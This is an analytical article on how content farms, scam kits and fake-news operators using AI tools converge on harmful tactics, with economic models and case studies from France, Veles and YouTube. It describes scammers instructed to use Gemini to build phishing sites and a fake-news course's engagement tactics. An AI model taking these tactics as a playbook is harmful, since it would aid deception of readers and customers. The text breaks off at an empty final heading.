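# Harmful Strategies That Emerge When Many Independent Actors Optimize With AI Tools

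## What it means for a market to find a harmful strategy

A market "finds" a harmful strategy when its participants settle on a practice that hurts customers or people outside the market, although none of them planned that outcome for the market as a whole. Participants try many things separately, and whatever is profitable tends to spread. Economists have written about this process since at least 1950, and AI risk researchers have more recently given it their own names. AI tools are relevant because they let thousands of publishers, marketers and sellers write, test and revise material at very little cost.

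The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "phishing"*, quotes a report of a Google legal filing about a group called Outsider Enterprise. The group used the messaging app Telegram to equip would-be scammers who could not build a fraudulent website themselves. It offered nearly 300 scam templates and, reportedly, instructions for using Google's Gemini AI to make sites that imitate Google, YouTube and New York's E-ZPass toll system. Each customer could then run a separate campaign for private gain, using a general-purpose model not built for fraud.

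### The loop, and which cases count

The process has four parts:

1. A reward signal, which is the measured quantity that a market pays for: clicks, watch time, ranking position, sales.
2. Varied attempts. Many optimizers (people, firms or programs that repeatedly adjust what they do to raise a measured payoff) each try something a little different.
3. Selection. Attempts that raise the signal earn money and continue. The others run out of money, or their makers drop them.
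4. Copying. Other optimizers see what worked and do the same.

Copies are seldom exact, so copying also produces new variants, and the loop starts over. Outsider Enterprise sold ready-made templates, so newcomers did not have to watch successful scammers and work out their methods. AI tools speed up the attempts and the copying, but they need not change the reward signal.

A case belongs to this family when the actors decide separately, each pursues its own payoff, and the harm comes from the incentive they share or from their combined actions, rather than from a goal inside one model. A government office that runs a thousand fake accounts doesn't qualify, because it is a single actor. Volunteers who spread false medical advice out of conviction don't qualify either, because they aren't pursuing a payoff. A chatbot that its developer accidentally trained to flatter people is also excluded,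 because it would flatter them even if it had no competitors.

Individual operators may well intend to deceive, as the customers of Outsider Enterprise presumably did. But nobody designs the pattern across the population: which scams become common, how many reach an ordinary phone in a week, and how hard it becomes for a real toll agency to send a text that anyone believes.

### Harm per use and harm in total

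Some tactics cause per-use harm, meaning that each use does damage on its own. If a seller tells a customer that a supplement cures diabetes, that customer is worse off even if no other seller makes the claim. An investigator could in principle count this harm case by case.

Cumulative harm appears only when many acts, each nearly harmless, add up. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, recalls mid-1990s emails that promised penis enlargement. They annoyed most recipients, but enough must have bought something to keep the senders in business. Each email takes only a second to delete, but an inbox full of them is close to useless. A content farm, an operation that publishes large volumes of cheap material to earn advertising or referral money, can make search results close to useless in the same way, even if its pages contain no false statements.

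Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. The spammer and the buyer both gained from their deal, while everyone else wasted time deleting spam. Deceiving a customer is different because it harms a party to the deal. Frigato and Santos Arteaga also distinguish negative externalities from deceptions that exploit a consumer's biases or ignorance in *Neoclassical Economics beyond Externalities*. The distinction matters for remedies because a deceived customer can complain, sue or shop elsewhere, while someone who only deletes spam was never the spammer's customer and has no business to withdraw.

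### Selection without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) explains how a population can arrive at an effective tactic even if its members do not know what they are doing, and most later accounts rely on its explanation. Alchian objected to the prevailing assumption that firms maximize profit. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap, so "maximize profit" does not tell a manager which action to take. Firms that actually make a profit still survive and the others fail, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. To survive, a firm need only do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly.

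In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, because travelers on the other roads will have run out of gas. The observer might be tempted to call the remaining travelers farsighted, although none of them planned anything. If the gasoline were moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, even though no traveler had changed course.

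Alchian then reintroduced some purposeful behavior. Businesses look for what successful enterprises have in common and copy it. Some copy badly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Imitation plays the role of heredity in biology, innovation the role of mutation, and profit the role of natural selection. Alchian attributed success to a "blanketing shotgun process" rather than to any one firm's careful search. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit Alchian's paper with anticipating modern behavioral economics, because it yields predictions without assuming rational maximizers.

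In this argument, how common a practice becomes depends on how likely somebody is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. AI tools that make text nearly free to produce raise the first probability, even if they don't raise the second. As a result, people now try tactics that no copywriter would have spent an afternoon on.

Alchian also gave two reasons not to assume that a practice survives because it works well. The first is luck, which he illustrated with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing by chance alone. A tactic that successful publishers share may likewise have spread through luck and copying, without contributing to their success. The second reason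 is that trial and error does not reliably find the best available tactic. Alchian compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock and never reach the top of the mound. A market may therefore get stuck on a practice that is bad for readers and not especially good for publishers.

A tactic that survives is not necessarily harmful, because Alchian's criterion was profit, and a firm can profit by pleasing customers or by fooling them. Harm usually arises through Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that when people have a stake in a measure, they work on the measure, and it stops tracking what it used to track. Clicks were a fair sign of interest until headline writers learned to get clicks for articles that disappoint. In a footnote about pricing rules, Alchian describes a driver who tries to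 control a car's speed by setting the speedometer needle by hand, and the image fits here too.

### Why somebody exploits the weakness

*Phishing for Phools* (2015), by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, gives a reason to expect deception in particular. The book uses "phish" to mean getting people, online or off, to do something that serves the phisher and not the target. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the idea went back to conversations with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Psychology, Kahneman had said, treats humans as machines prone to error, while the basic notion of economics is equilibrium, a state in which no actor can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If there is an opportunity for profit, someone takes it. Akerlof combined the two ideas by arguing that predictable human errors are such opportunities, and that some businesses deciding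 where to invest will look for them. He and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium.

Which firm finds a harmful strategy first hardly matters. Akerlof and Shiller write that if the bakery chain Cinnabon had not used the smell of cinnamon rolls to tempt airport travelers, someone else would have had a similar idea sooner or later. Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes phishing stronger. A firm with thin margins does not have the "leeway to experiment with not doing it". He added that phishing has its own technological progress, because people learn from watching others.

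Gary Galles, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, objects that self-interested people, rather than markets, cause deception. He adds that many owners accept lower returns to earn their money decently, and that entrepreneurs can sell protection against phishing. Kling, at Econlib, doubts that Cinnabon deceives anyone, since nobody mistakes an iced roll for healthy food. He also complains that the book moves from deliberate trickery to by-products, since no banker set out to destabilize the economy. This is a fair criticism of the word "phishing", but it does not weaken the wider argument, because Alchian's selection works on results whatever the motive, and cumulative harm is usually an unintended by-product. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic analysis of the same equilibrium, finds that it could benefit consumers, so the existence of such an equilibrium does not show how much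 damage it does.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument beyond commerce in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". When competitors are all trying to maximize one quantity, Alexander argues, a chance arises to gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it pull ahead, and the others follow or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same position relative to their rivals as before, but without the thing they sacrificed. "Moloch's Bargain", a later experiment with language models trained to win audiences, takes its name from the essay.

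In Alexander's coffee example, a plantation cannot let quality fall too far, or customers will stop buying. Suppose growers then discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes coffee drinkers sick, and the drinkers do not know. Growers can now sell coffee that harms their customers, and competition pushes them to use the pesticide. According to Alexander, spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers or voters, and coordination through laws and norms ordinarily restrain such competition. New technology can quickly remove a physical limit, as it has with the number of articles a person can write in a day.

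Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too pessimistic, and suggests that people who are 95% selfish instead of 100% could escape many of the traps. That may be true in a village or a profession, where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. It is less likely in a market anyone can enter, because a few entirely selfish newcomers can take the business that more scrupulous people turn down.

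### When reputation keeps sellers honest

The most serious objection is that markets also select for honesty. Kling thinks that in many markets, competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that the surviving firms are mostly decent. He faults Akerlof and Shiller for giving no criteria that would predict where phishing prevails, though the economics of reputation had supplied one such criterion decades earlier.

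Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to make a seller keep a promise. The necessary and sufficient condition that Klein and Leffler derive is that the price exceed the costs a seller could recover by so much that a cheat loses more in future earnings, discounted to the present, than the cheating brings in. A simplified version shows what it depends on. Let an honest seller earn a premium of *m* dollars a month above cost, let the monthly interest rate be *r*, and let cheating bring a one-time gain of *G*. If cheating ends all later sales, the seller forfeits *m*/*r*, and honesty pays when

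*m*/*r* > *G*.

With a premium of $100 a month and interest of 1% a month, a seller caught swindling stands to lose $10,000, so a $2,000 swindle is unprofitable if buyers are sure to notice. If they have only a 5% chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to $500 and the swindle becomes profitable. A seller who can close the shop and reopen under another name for $50 loses little more than that and the time it takes to win buyers again.

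This also explains Shiller's remark about thin margins. Under perfect competition the price falls to cost, *m* goes to zero, and the seller has no future earnings to protect. Honest markets of this kind therefore need prices somewhat above the competitive level. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) reached a similar result for goods whose quality buyers cannot see before they pay. The premium deters sellers from cutting quality and repays what they spent on building a reputation. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) had shown that even a working reputation is imperfect, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

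So reputation works when buyers come back, can tell afterwards what they got, and know whom to blame, and when the seller has a premium to lose. It works better where reliable information is cheap. *"Fly-By-Night" Firms and the Market for Product Reviews* (Faulhaber and Yao, 1989) presents a model in which cheaper product information leads to more high-quality firms and fewer that take the money and vanish. MacLeod surveys the literature on contracts and finds that the efficiency of such mechanisms depends heavily on the kind of good.

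Much of the online economy meets these conditions poorly. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) described tens of thousands of internet sellers who had no standing in any community, rarely dealt with the same buyer twice, and so were tempted to exaggerate. Buyers' reviews partly make up for this, though Shiller points out that sellers can manipulate them. A reader who reaches a content farm from a search page may never learn the site's name, and the owner can register a new one. A newspaper with paying subscribers meets the conditions much better. Where the harm is cumulative, reputation has little effect because the people harmed were never customers.

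Long-established reputations can fail too. The credit-rating agencies had built theirs over almost a century. In Akerlof's IMF interview, the trouble began when finance grew more competitive and agencies began to lose business if they gave low ratings. The public still relied on the ratings, the agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and the crash of 2008 followed. Galles instead blames too little competition, because government barriers shielded the agencies from competitors who would have rated more accurately. Kling adds that many banks kept the securities they had created, which looks more like self-deception than a con.

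### One bad model, or many ordinary ones

Work on AI safety has mostly focused on a single system with the wrong goal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) asked researchers to look instead for processes that reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front may change several times on the way. The process is robust to these disruptions, and it is agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does what. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains it in terms of roles. He holds that the structure of a market, including monopolies, unions and regulators, accounts for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

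Critch's main illustrations are fictional and end in human extinction. Companies automate their managers first in one story and their engineers first in another, but competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in both. These stories are not evidence about clickbait or search spam, but the idea of a control loop applies there too. Competition keeps pushing participants toward whatever produces more, so removing one of them doesn't change the direction.

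Poor alignment may explain some of Critch's stories about companies whose AI ruins their customers, and better alignment may fix those cases. It does not explain the case of a publisher who asks for two hundred articles on car insurance and gets them, because the model did what its user wanted, as did the models of a thousand other publishers.

If a single misaligned model causes harm, its developer can look for the fault, retrain the model or withdraw it, and the repair reaches everyone who uses the developer's service. When many actors optimize independently, there may be no fault to repair in any model. If one developer refuses a task, users can turn to another, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. If a platform bans an operator, another can step in and earn the same money. Critch notes that talking a whole group out of a restaurant is sometimes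 easier than talking one member out of it, and considers changes to individual agents and changes to the competitive pressure complementary, and arguably both necessary.

In Alchian's terms, changing the pressure means moving the gasoline. Google partly did this by blocking scam texts, since a blocked text earns its sender nothing, whichever model built the website it links to. According to the report that Schneier quotes, the company worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block many of the messages, and a detection feature on phones apparently stops 10 billion scam texts a month.

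## How advertising and platform payments reward mass-produced content

Most content farms run on advertising money, which plays the role of gasoline in Alchian's story. Advertisers pay to appear in front of whoever opens an article, and the payment goes through a series of automatic steps, none of which requires anyone to judge whether the article was worth opening.

### From a page to a payout

The operator, the person or company that runs the farm, needs visitors for each page it publishes. A farm has few loyal readers, so it depends on a platform to send them. In France that platform is usually Google. In *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, Krug and Manach (2025) found that 77% of visits to AI-generated news sites came just after the visitor had used a Google service. Operators aim above all for Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in the Google app and on Android phones. Discover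 chooses stories based on a user's past searches and activity, so a page can reach people who weren't looking for anything.

Programmatic advertising is the automatic buying and placing of online ads, usually without the advertiser choosing each site. An advertiser decides beforehand what sort of person to reach and how much to pay. When someone visits a site, software compares the bids for that visitor while the page loads, and the winning ad fills the space. The ad company charges the advertiser, keeps a share and passes the rest to the site's operator. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) explains that Discover itself pays the French sites nothing. Their ad income comes through Google's AdSense service, so Google can supply both the reader and the ad.

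Sites in this chain are rewarded for each view, whether or not the reader is satisfied. Krug and Manach found that visitors spent 25 seconds per page on AI news sites, compared with 68 seconds on news sites in general, and opened three pages a day instead of ten. Those figures would worry a newspaper trying to sell subscriptions, but 25 seconds is long enough for a content farm to display an ad.

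### Whose money it is

The advertisers include very large companies. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, describes an AI content farm called News 24. In October 2025, the site claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime, but Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The article carried ads for Expedia, AT&T, Priceline, Hotels.com, Skechers, GoDaddy and Google-owned YouTube.

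NewsGuard's 2026 announcement also repeats a finding that as many as 141 major brands had advertised on such sites within two months. The announcement doesn't date the figure, which comes from a June 2023 report. It shows that big advertisers were paying for this material early on, but not how many do so now. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advertisers a list of sites to avoid.

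Nothing suggests that these brands chose to advertise on these sites. The French Sénat's *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026), which summarizes an inquiry into online news, recommends mandatory disclosure of the sites where ads run, so that advertisers can exclude those that spread disinformation. Advertisers would have little need for this disclosure if they could already see where their ads ran.

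### What a two-cent article changes

Suppose an operator earns $5 for every thousand views. An article that costs *C* dollars to make then breaks even at

*V* = 1,000 × *C* / 5 views.

At $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $20 from a freelance writer needs 4,000 views to break even, while one that a language model produces for $0.02 needs only 4. These figures, and the later ones that use the $5 rate, are illustrative. Actual ad rates vary widely by country and subject, and the figures leave out the cost of running the site.

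The cost per article also falls when people remain involved, though by less. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site that relies mainly on one writer, who publishes more than 50 stories a day and appears to make heavy use of AI. If such a writer cost $200 a day, each story would cost at most $4 and break even at 800 views. Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who co-wrote the audience study with Krug, has seen 500 articles published under a single byline in a day, several of them versions of the same story. At the same wage, each article would cost 40 cents and break even at 80 views.

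The larger effect is on which ideas are worth trying. Suppose an article either earns nothing or gets 100,000 views and earns $500. An operator who pays a writer $20 per article needs at least one success in 25 to avoid a loss, while an operator who generates articles for two cents each needs only one in 25,000. An idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would earn an average of 50 cents per article, which is far less than the first operator spends but 25 times what the second spends.

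With $1,000 to spend, the first publisher can try 50 such ideas and has about a 95% chance of having no successes and earning nothing. The second can try 50,000 and expects about 50 successes, worth $25,000 in total. The other 49,950 articles cost $999 and stay online, where readers and search engines have to get past them. This is the cumulative harm described earlier. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares this strategy to a brute-force attack, in which a hacker tries every possible password until one works.

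The odds worsen as more people take part, which this arithmetic leaves out. Readers have limited time, and each new farm competes with the existing ones for the same places in a feed. Some French operators told Manach that their market was already "overcrowded" and that they had begun looking at other countries.

Cheap text doesn't bring in readers by itself. *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (Plagiarism Today, 2026) describes a site that had failed before anyone exposed it, because it was ugly, covered no particular subject or region and gave people no reason to visit. *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports heavy third-quarter losses at Paradium.AI, the former Arena Group, after it went "all in" on AI. AI may not have caused these losses, but they show that a publisher can adopt this cheap way of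 producing content and still lose money.

Honest reporting gains much less from the fall in costs. The Sénat inquiry notes that original, verified news remains expensive because most of its cost is employing professional journalists. An advertising auction that pays by the view does not compensate publishers for that higher cost.

### Bonuses, commissions and links

Some operators can make money without a website, because many social platforms share advertising revenue with the people who post or pay them bonuses based on views. During the 2026 football World Cup, fact-checkers in Europe flagged many unlabeled AI images of hypersexualized female fans. They verified cases in seven countries, including Belgium and Brazil. According to EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that tracks disinformation, the fact-checkers saw platforms' payment schemes as the main driver. A single image does little damage,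 but operators have an incentive to post hundreds and see which ones spread.

Affiliate fees are commissions that a seller pays a site when a reader follows the site's link to a recommended product and buys it. Because the site earns money from sales, a reviewer can bring in more by praising whatever pays best. Techdirt's *The Real Money In Modern ‘Journalism’ Now Involves Filling The Internet* discusses AdVon Commerce, a company behind AI-made product reviews on the sites of established news brands such as *Sports Illustrated*. According to a passage that Techdirt quotes, it would break US consumer-protection law if companies paid for places in those reviews and the pages didn't disclose it.

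Affiliate spending is moving from review sites to individual creators and cashback services, while the market as a whole, worth $13.81 billion, is still growing. According to the trade site webhosting.today (2026), affiliate revenue fell 24% in the first half of 2026 at Future, the publisher of TechRadar, and has dropped by more than a third at Penske Media since late 2024. By Alchian's reasoning, mass production should follow that spending. One example is Rosabella, a company that used AI-made content to sell supplements through TikTok's shop, according to an investigation cited in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*. The company matched its computer-generated presenters to its customers, with a 50-year-old selling health products to 50-year-olds. Some of the supplements were under recall, and selling those is a per-use harm.

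Selling links can make money even if a site has no readers. Search engines treat a link from another site as a sign of quality, so companies that want a higher ranking will pay for one. An operator with a hundred plausible-looking news sites can sell links on all of them, and the articles exist mainly to make the sites look active. A single link sold for $50 would pay for 2,500 articles at two cents each. Some operators now also sell mentions meant for chatbots. This is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means shaping web material so that AI chatbots and AI search cite or recommend it.

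### Manach's count of French AI news sites

Manach, who writes for the French news site Next, has followed these businesses closely. In early 2024 his Google Alerts began sending him to news sites he had never heard of, and he discovered that their journalists did not exist. The articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of other reporters' work, changed enough that nobody could call them duplicates. His count of such sites has since grown to more than 15,000, according to Waugh, Krug and Manach, and Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*.

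| Date | French AI news sites identified |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 70 |
| September 2024 | more than 250 |
| December 2024 | more than 500 |
| February 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 |
| July 2026 | more than 15,000 |

Part of this growth comes from more people searching. Manach started alone, then brought in his journalism students and later the fact-checkers of the newspaper *Libération*. The list includes sites that use AI for all or only part of their content. Manach distrusts automatic detectors, so he judges sites by how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists anywhere else, who owns the domain, and which other sites share the same advertising account. He has a good reason to keep the full list private, since exposed operators tend to move to new addresses, but this prevents most outsiders from checking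 the total.

*Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, 2026) tracked 232 of the more successful sites on the list and found that 23 million people, nearly 40% of the French population, visited at least one of them in April 2026, up from 15.7 million six months earlier. GESTE represents established online publishers, who compete with these sites for advertising, but the visitor numbers come from Médiamétrie's regular audience panel.

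Much of the appeal comes from Google Discover. Most of the founders came from search engine optimization (SEO), the business of shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Manach calls Discover a "cash machine" that lets them hope for thousands of dollars a day. He told Jordaan that two operators had made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site. At $5 per thousand views, that would take over 400 million views, so either the site earned far more per view or the figure is too high. Manach says the site succeeded because people spent a long time on a deceptive article, picking it apart and writing complaints to the editors, and Google's system treated that time as a sign that they liked it.

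Discover also recommended false stories. One announced that banknotes would disappear from France in October 2025, another that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. A third reported a giant dodo-like predator under the Antarctic ice. Manach thinks that frightening headlines draw more clicks, and that some operators publish falsehoods knowingly while others publish whatever the model makes up without checking it. The ad auction works the same way for both. He watched one SEO professional publish thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat or food washed in bleach.

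Google told Waugh that its systems keep "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Krug and Manach's numbers are compatible with that, since only 251 of the 8,900 sites, less than 3%, had ever been among the 1,000 that Discover recommended most. But Manach also found that in the summer of 2025 almost a fifth of those 1,000 sites were AI-generated. If there are enough farms, Google can block nearly all of them and the rest can still make up a fifth of the list. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, reports that Discover now also uses signals that Google developed to combat such material in its search engine.

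### How independent the operators are

Far fewer than 15,000 independent operators launched the 15,000 sites. Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators, mostly individuals or tiny companies, had launched more than 75% of them, an average of at least 37 sites each. About 100 of these operators run link farms, which are networks of more than 20 sites that exist largely to place links, and some have more than 100 sites. Manach also mentions networks of over 10,000 sites. If all the sites in one of those networks were on the French list, a single operator would account for two-thirds of the list.

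The audience is concentrated as well. In October 2025 the largest publisher in Krug and Manach's data reached 7.3 million people, almost half of everyone who visited any of the sites that month. Google removed nine sites from Discover in France on the night of November 3, 2026, and all nine belonged to three companies, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an automated digest of Next's reporting. Those nine sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in the country.

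Much of the French case was therefore planned rather than emergent. One person who builds a hundred sites that link to each other is carrying out a plan, much like the government office with its thousand fake accounts. Market forces do seem to be at work between operators, however. Manach knew of 120 companies and editors in July 2025 and of more than 200 by December. They compete for the same feed, and nobody appears to direct them.

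Even separate operators may have learned to run content farms in the same place. Columbia Journalism Review's *when the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* links a number of content farms to an Algerian company, the SS Tech Agency, many of whose editors came from one university, where the head of several farms teaches. People with the same teacher will try fewer different things than an equal number of strangers. A few hundred operators can therefore fairly, if loosely, be called independent, but the term fits their sites poorly.

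### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media built a similar network in the English-language press under names that readers already trusted. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run the company, which is registered in Singapore. They settled in Vietnam, where living and labor were cheap. According to AV Club's *Read This*, they first used gig writers there and in the Philippines to produce large amounts of inexpensive text. Former insiders told the technology site Futurism that the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*).

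Brown Brothers Media also bought publications, including the marketing title DMNews in February 2025. It paid six figures for Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch technology site, according to City AM's *Brown Brothers Media Acquires European Startup Media Platform Silicon Canals*. It also acquired Space Daily, the parenting site The Artful Parent and the vegan lifestyle magazine VegOut. VegOut's founder, who had run the magazine for about ten years, later complained that the buyers had made it "just another AI-written content website".

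Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. They also found plagiarism and fake authors with false credentials. Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that one byline at Space Daily belonged to a NASA engineer who did not exist. The company admitted, to varying degrees, that AI assisted its writing, but Futurism concluded that AI had written much of the material entirely.

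Buyers pay six figures for an old publication's website, even though articles cost almost nothing, because readers recognize its name and its record helps it rank. A language model can't generate either of these. Shapiro's sellers build a reputation slowly, but a buyer can purchase an existing one and profit from it until readers and ranking systems notice that the quality has fallen. At $5 per thousand views, a $100,000 purchase pays for itself after 20 million views.

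Brown Brothers Media claimed in 2025 to have more than 50 million page views a month and named Discover as one source of its readers. At $5 per thousand page views, 50 million views would bring in $250,000 a month. Only the company can verify its traffic, but AV Club, summarizing the Futurism report, puts it above NPR's and close to *The Washington Post*'s.

Most of the visitors seemed to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes the network's publications appearing at the very top of Google News's "For You" tab. They had very long, emotionally manipulative headlines, and their many slight variations on one story pushed other outlets' reporting down the page. An article costs two cents, so the network can produce ten versions of a story for twenty cents and needs only one of them to catch on.

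The company began deleting large amounts of content once the reporters started asking questions. Google gave the reporters a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. Its approach seemed to change after their investigation appeared on September 17, 2026. By September 30, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing across its network, at least temporarily.

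## How harmful tactics are discovered and copied

French content-farm operators and Brown Brothers Media both filled Google's feeds with alarming headlines under the names of invented journalists. One may have learned the method from the other, both may have learned it from a third party, or each may have developed it independently. The results look much the same from outside, but the explanation matters for stopping similar tactics at their source.

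### Discovery as parallel search

Suppose that *N* optimizers each try *k* variants of what they do, and that any one variant has a probability *p* of turning out both profitable and harmful. A single attempt misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *Nk* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nk*), so the chance that somebody finds such a tactic is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nk*).

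If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (*p*) and 1,000 participants (*N*) try 20 variants each (*k*), there is about an 86% chance that at least one participant succeeds, although each has only a 0.2% chance. If AI tools let everyone try 200 variants instead of 20, the chance that they all fail drops to about two in a billion. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, told NPR (2025) that people who post AI videos in bulk are trying to "win the algorithmic lottery".

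These inputs are invented, and *p* would be hard to measure in a real market. People also don't choose variants at random. A marketer who studies what already sells has better odds than one who guesses, and a platform that fixes a weakness lowers the odds for everyone. To discover a profitable tactic, a person also has to notice that the money came from the tactic rather than luck.

The most serious omission is copying, which makes attempts dependent on each other. If the thousand optimizers take their ideas from 50 courses, and everyone in a course tries the same 20 variants, they make only 1,000 different attempts in total. The chance of a discovery then falls from 86% to about 10%. Copying can also raise the chance of a discovery, since someone who alters a profitable tactic is more likely to find another than someone who starts from nothing.

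### How fast a tactic spreads

Now suppose that a tactic earns 1.2 times as much as the alternative in each round, and that people put their money wherever it earned the most. The ratio of resources behind the tactic to resources behind the alternative grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. A tactic with a 1% share starts at a ratio of 1 to 99, so it reaches half the market when

1.2^*t* = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.2 ≈ 25.2.

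The takeover therefore takes 26 full rounds, which is half a year if publishers review their results weekly and less than a month if they review them daily. If one of a thousand equal competitors has just discovered a tactic, the tactic starts at 0.1% and needs 38 rounds.

In practice, an advantage rarely stays at 1.2. It shrinks when others copy the tactic, as the French operators who called their market "overcrowded" found, and it can disappear suddenly when a platform changes its rules. A new tactic with one user may also die out by chance before it spreads.

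However, the calculation assumes that a tactic grows only through its own earnings, and teaching spreads it much faster. If the discoverer in a market of a thousand actors teaches 99 others, the tactic's share rises from 0.1% to 10% at once. Growth through earnings would have taken 26 rounds to reach 10%.

### Veles, 2016

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, young people in Veles, a town of 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, earned advertising money from false or misleading political stories for American readers. BuzzFeed News counted at least 140 US politics sites there, according to The Week's *A lot of your fake Donald Trump news is coming from millennials*, and some owners made up to $5,000 a month in a town where the average wage was $380.

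The Macedonian fake news publishers settled on pro-Trump material after trying other subjects. Mirko Ceselkoski, who taught many of them online marketing, told Hughes and Waismel-Manor in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* that some students began with health and celebrity pages, then found that politics drew more engagement and made more money. He said they ran ads against both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and the ads against Clinton did better. Wired's *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News* describes a teenager who spent a week on fake stories praising Bernie Sanders. He complained that Sanders's supporters "don't believe anything" without proof.

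Hughes and Waismel-Manor paid $797 to take Ceselkoski's course. It teaches students to list ten competing Facebook pages and "spy" on them daily, to spend up to $10 a day comparing versions of an ad, and to publish whichever version people share most. BuzzSumo, a $99-a-month service, shows them which stories are spreading. Copying a competitor's successful story saves the cost of testing one, and it lets a writer with poor English publish text that sounds American. Ceselkoski told the researchers that a page should be "80% truth, 20% not truth", because readers stop trusting a page that publishes only made-up stories.

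The evidence has weaknesses. Only three of Hughes and Waismel-Manor's nine field interviews were with people who produced fake news, and Ceselkoski has a commercial interest in his fame as "the man who helped Donald Trump win". OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* gives a partly different history centered on a local lawyer, Trajche Arsov, who had help from American conservative writers. But Arsov too recalled trying liberal content, and two brothers he knew had started with a car site. All of this happened before today's text generators existed, and the operators needed only a way to measure clicks and something to copy.

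### Children's videos on YouTube, 2017

In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the writer and artist James Bridle (2017) described how YouTube producers copy any format that small children like, making thousands of versions and packing every popular search term into the titles. There were at least 17 million versions of a nursery rhyme called "Finger Family". Producers also combined formats. In one video, the song plays while the heads of Disney characters land on the wrong bodies and a cartoon girl cries. Other videos were violent. In the official cartoon, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa Pig, but in an imitation that appeared on the first page of search results, the dentist more or less tortures her.

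Bridle compares these videos to T-shirts that read "Keep Calm and Knife Her". The seller had fed an unchecked list of verbs into an image generator. Nobody chose the slogan, and quite possibly nobody bought the shirt. Generating many variations automatically can therefore produce something vile even when nothing rewards it, although such a product is unlikely to spread unless it makes money.

Nobody has shown that the violent videos earned more than the gentle ones. Bridle could not tell whether pranksters, software or people imitating software had made a given video, and bots had inflated the view counts. The case is good evidence that videos were varied and copied, but weaker evidence that selection favored harmful ones.

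*Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) estimates that 1.1% of 233,337 videos related to "Elsagate", a nickname for the scandal, were unsuitable for toddlers, as were 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos. By the same formula as before, a child who saw 63 videos drawn at random from the first group would have an even chance of seeing at least one unsuitable video. YouTube's recommendations aren't random, and *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019) reports that they sometimes led to disturbing videos because these resembled harmless ones. Some examples were still online in May 2022, according to *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022).

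### AI images on Facebook, 2024

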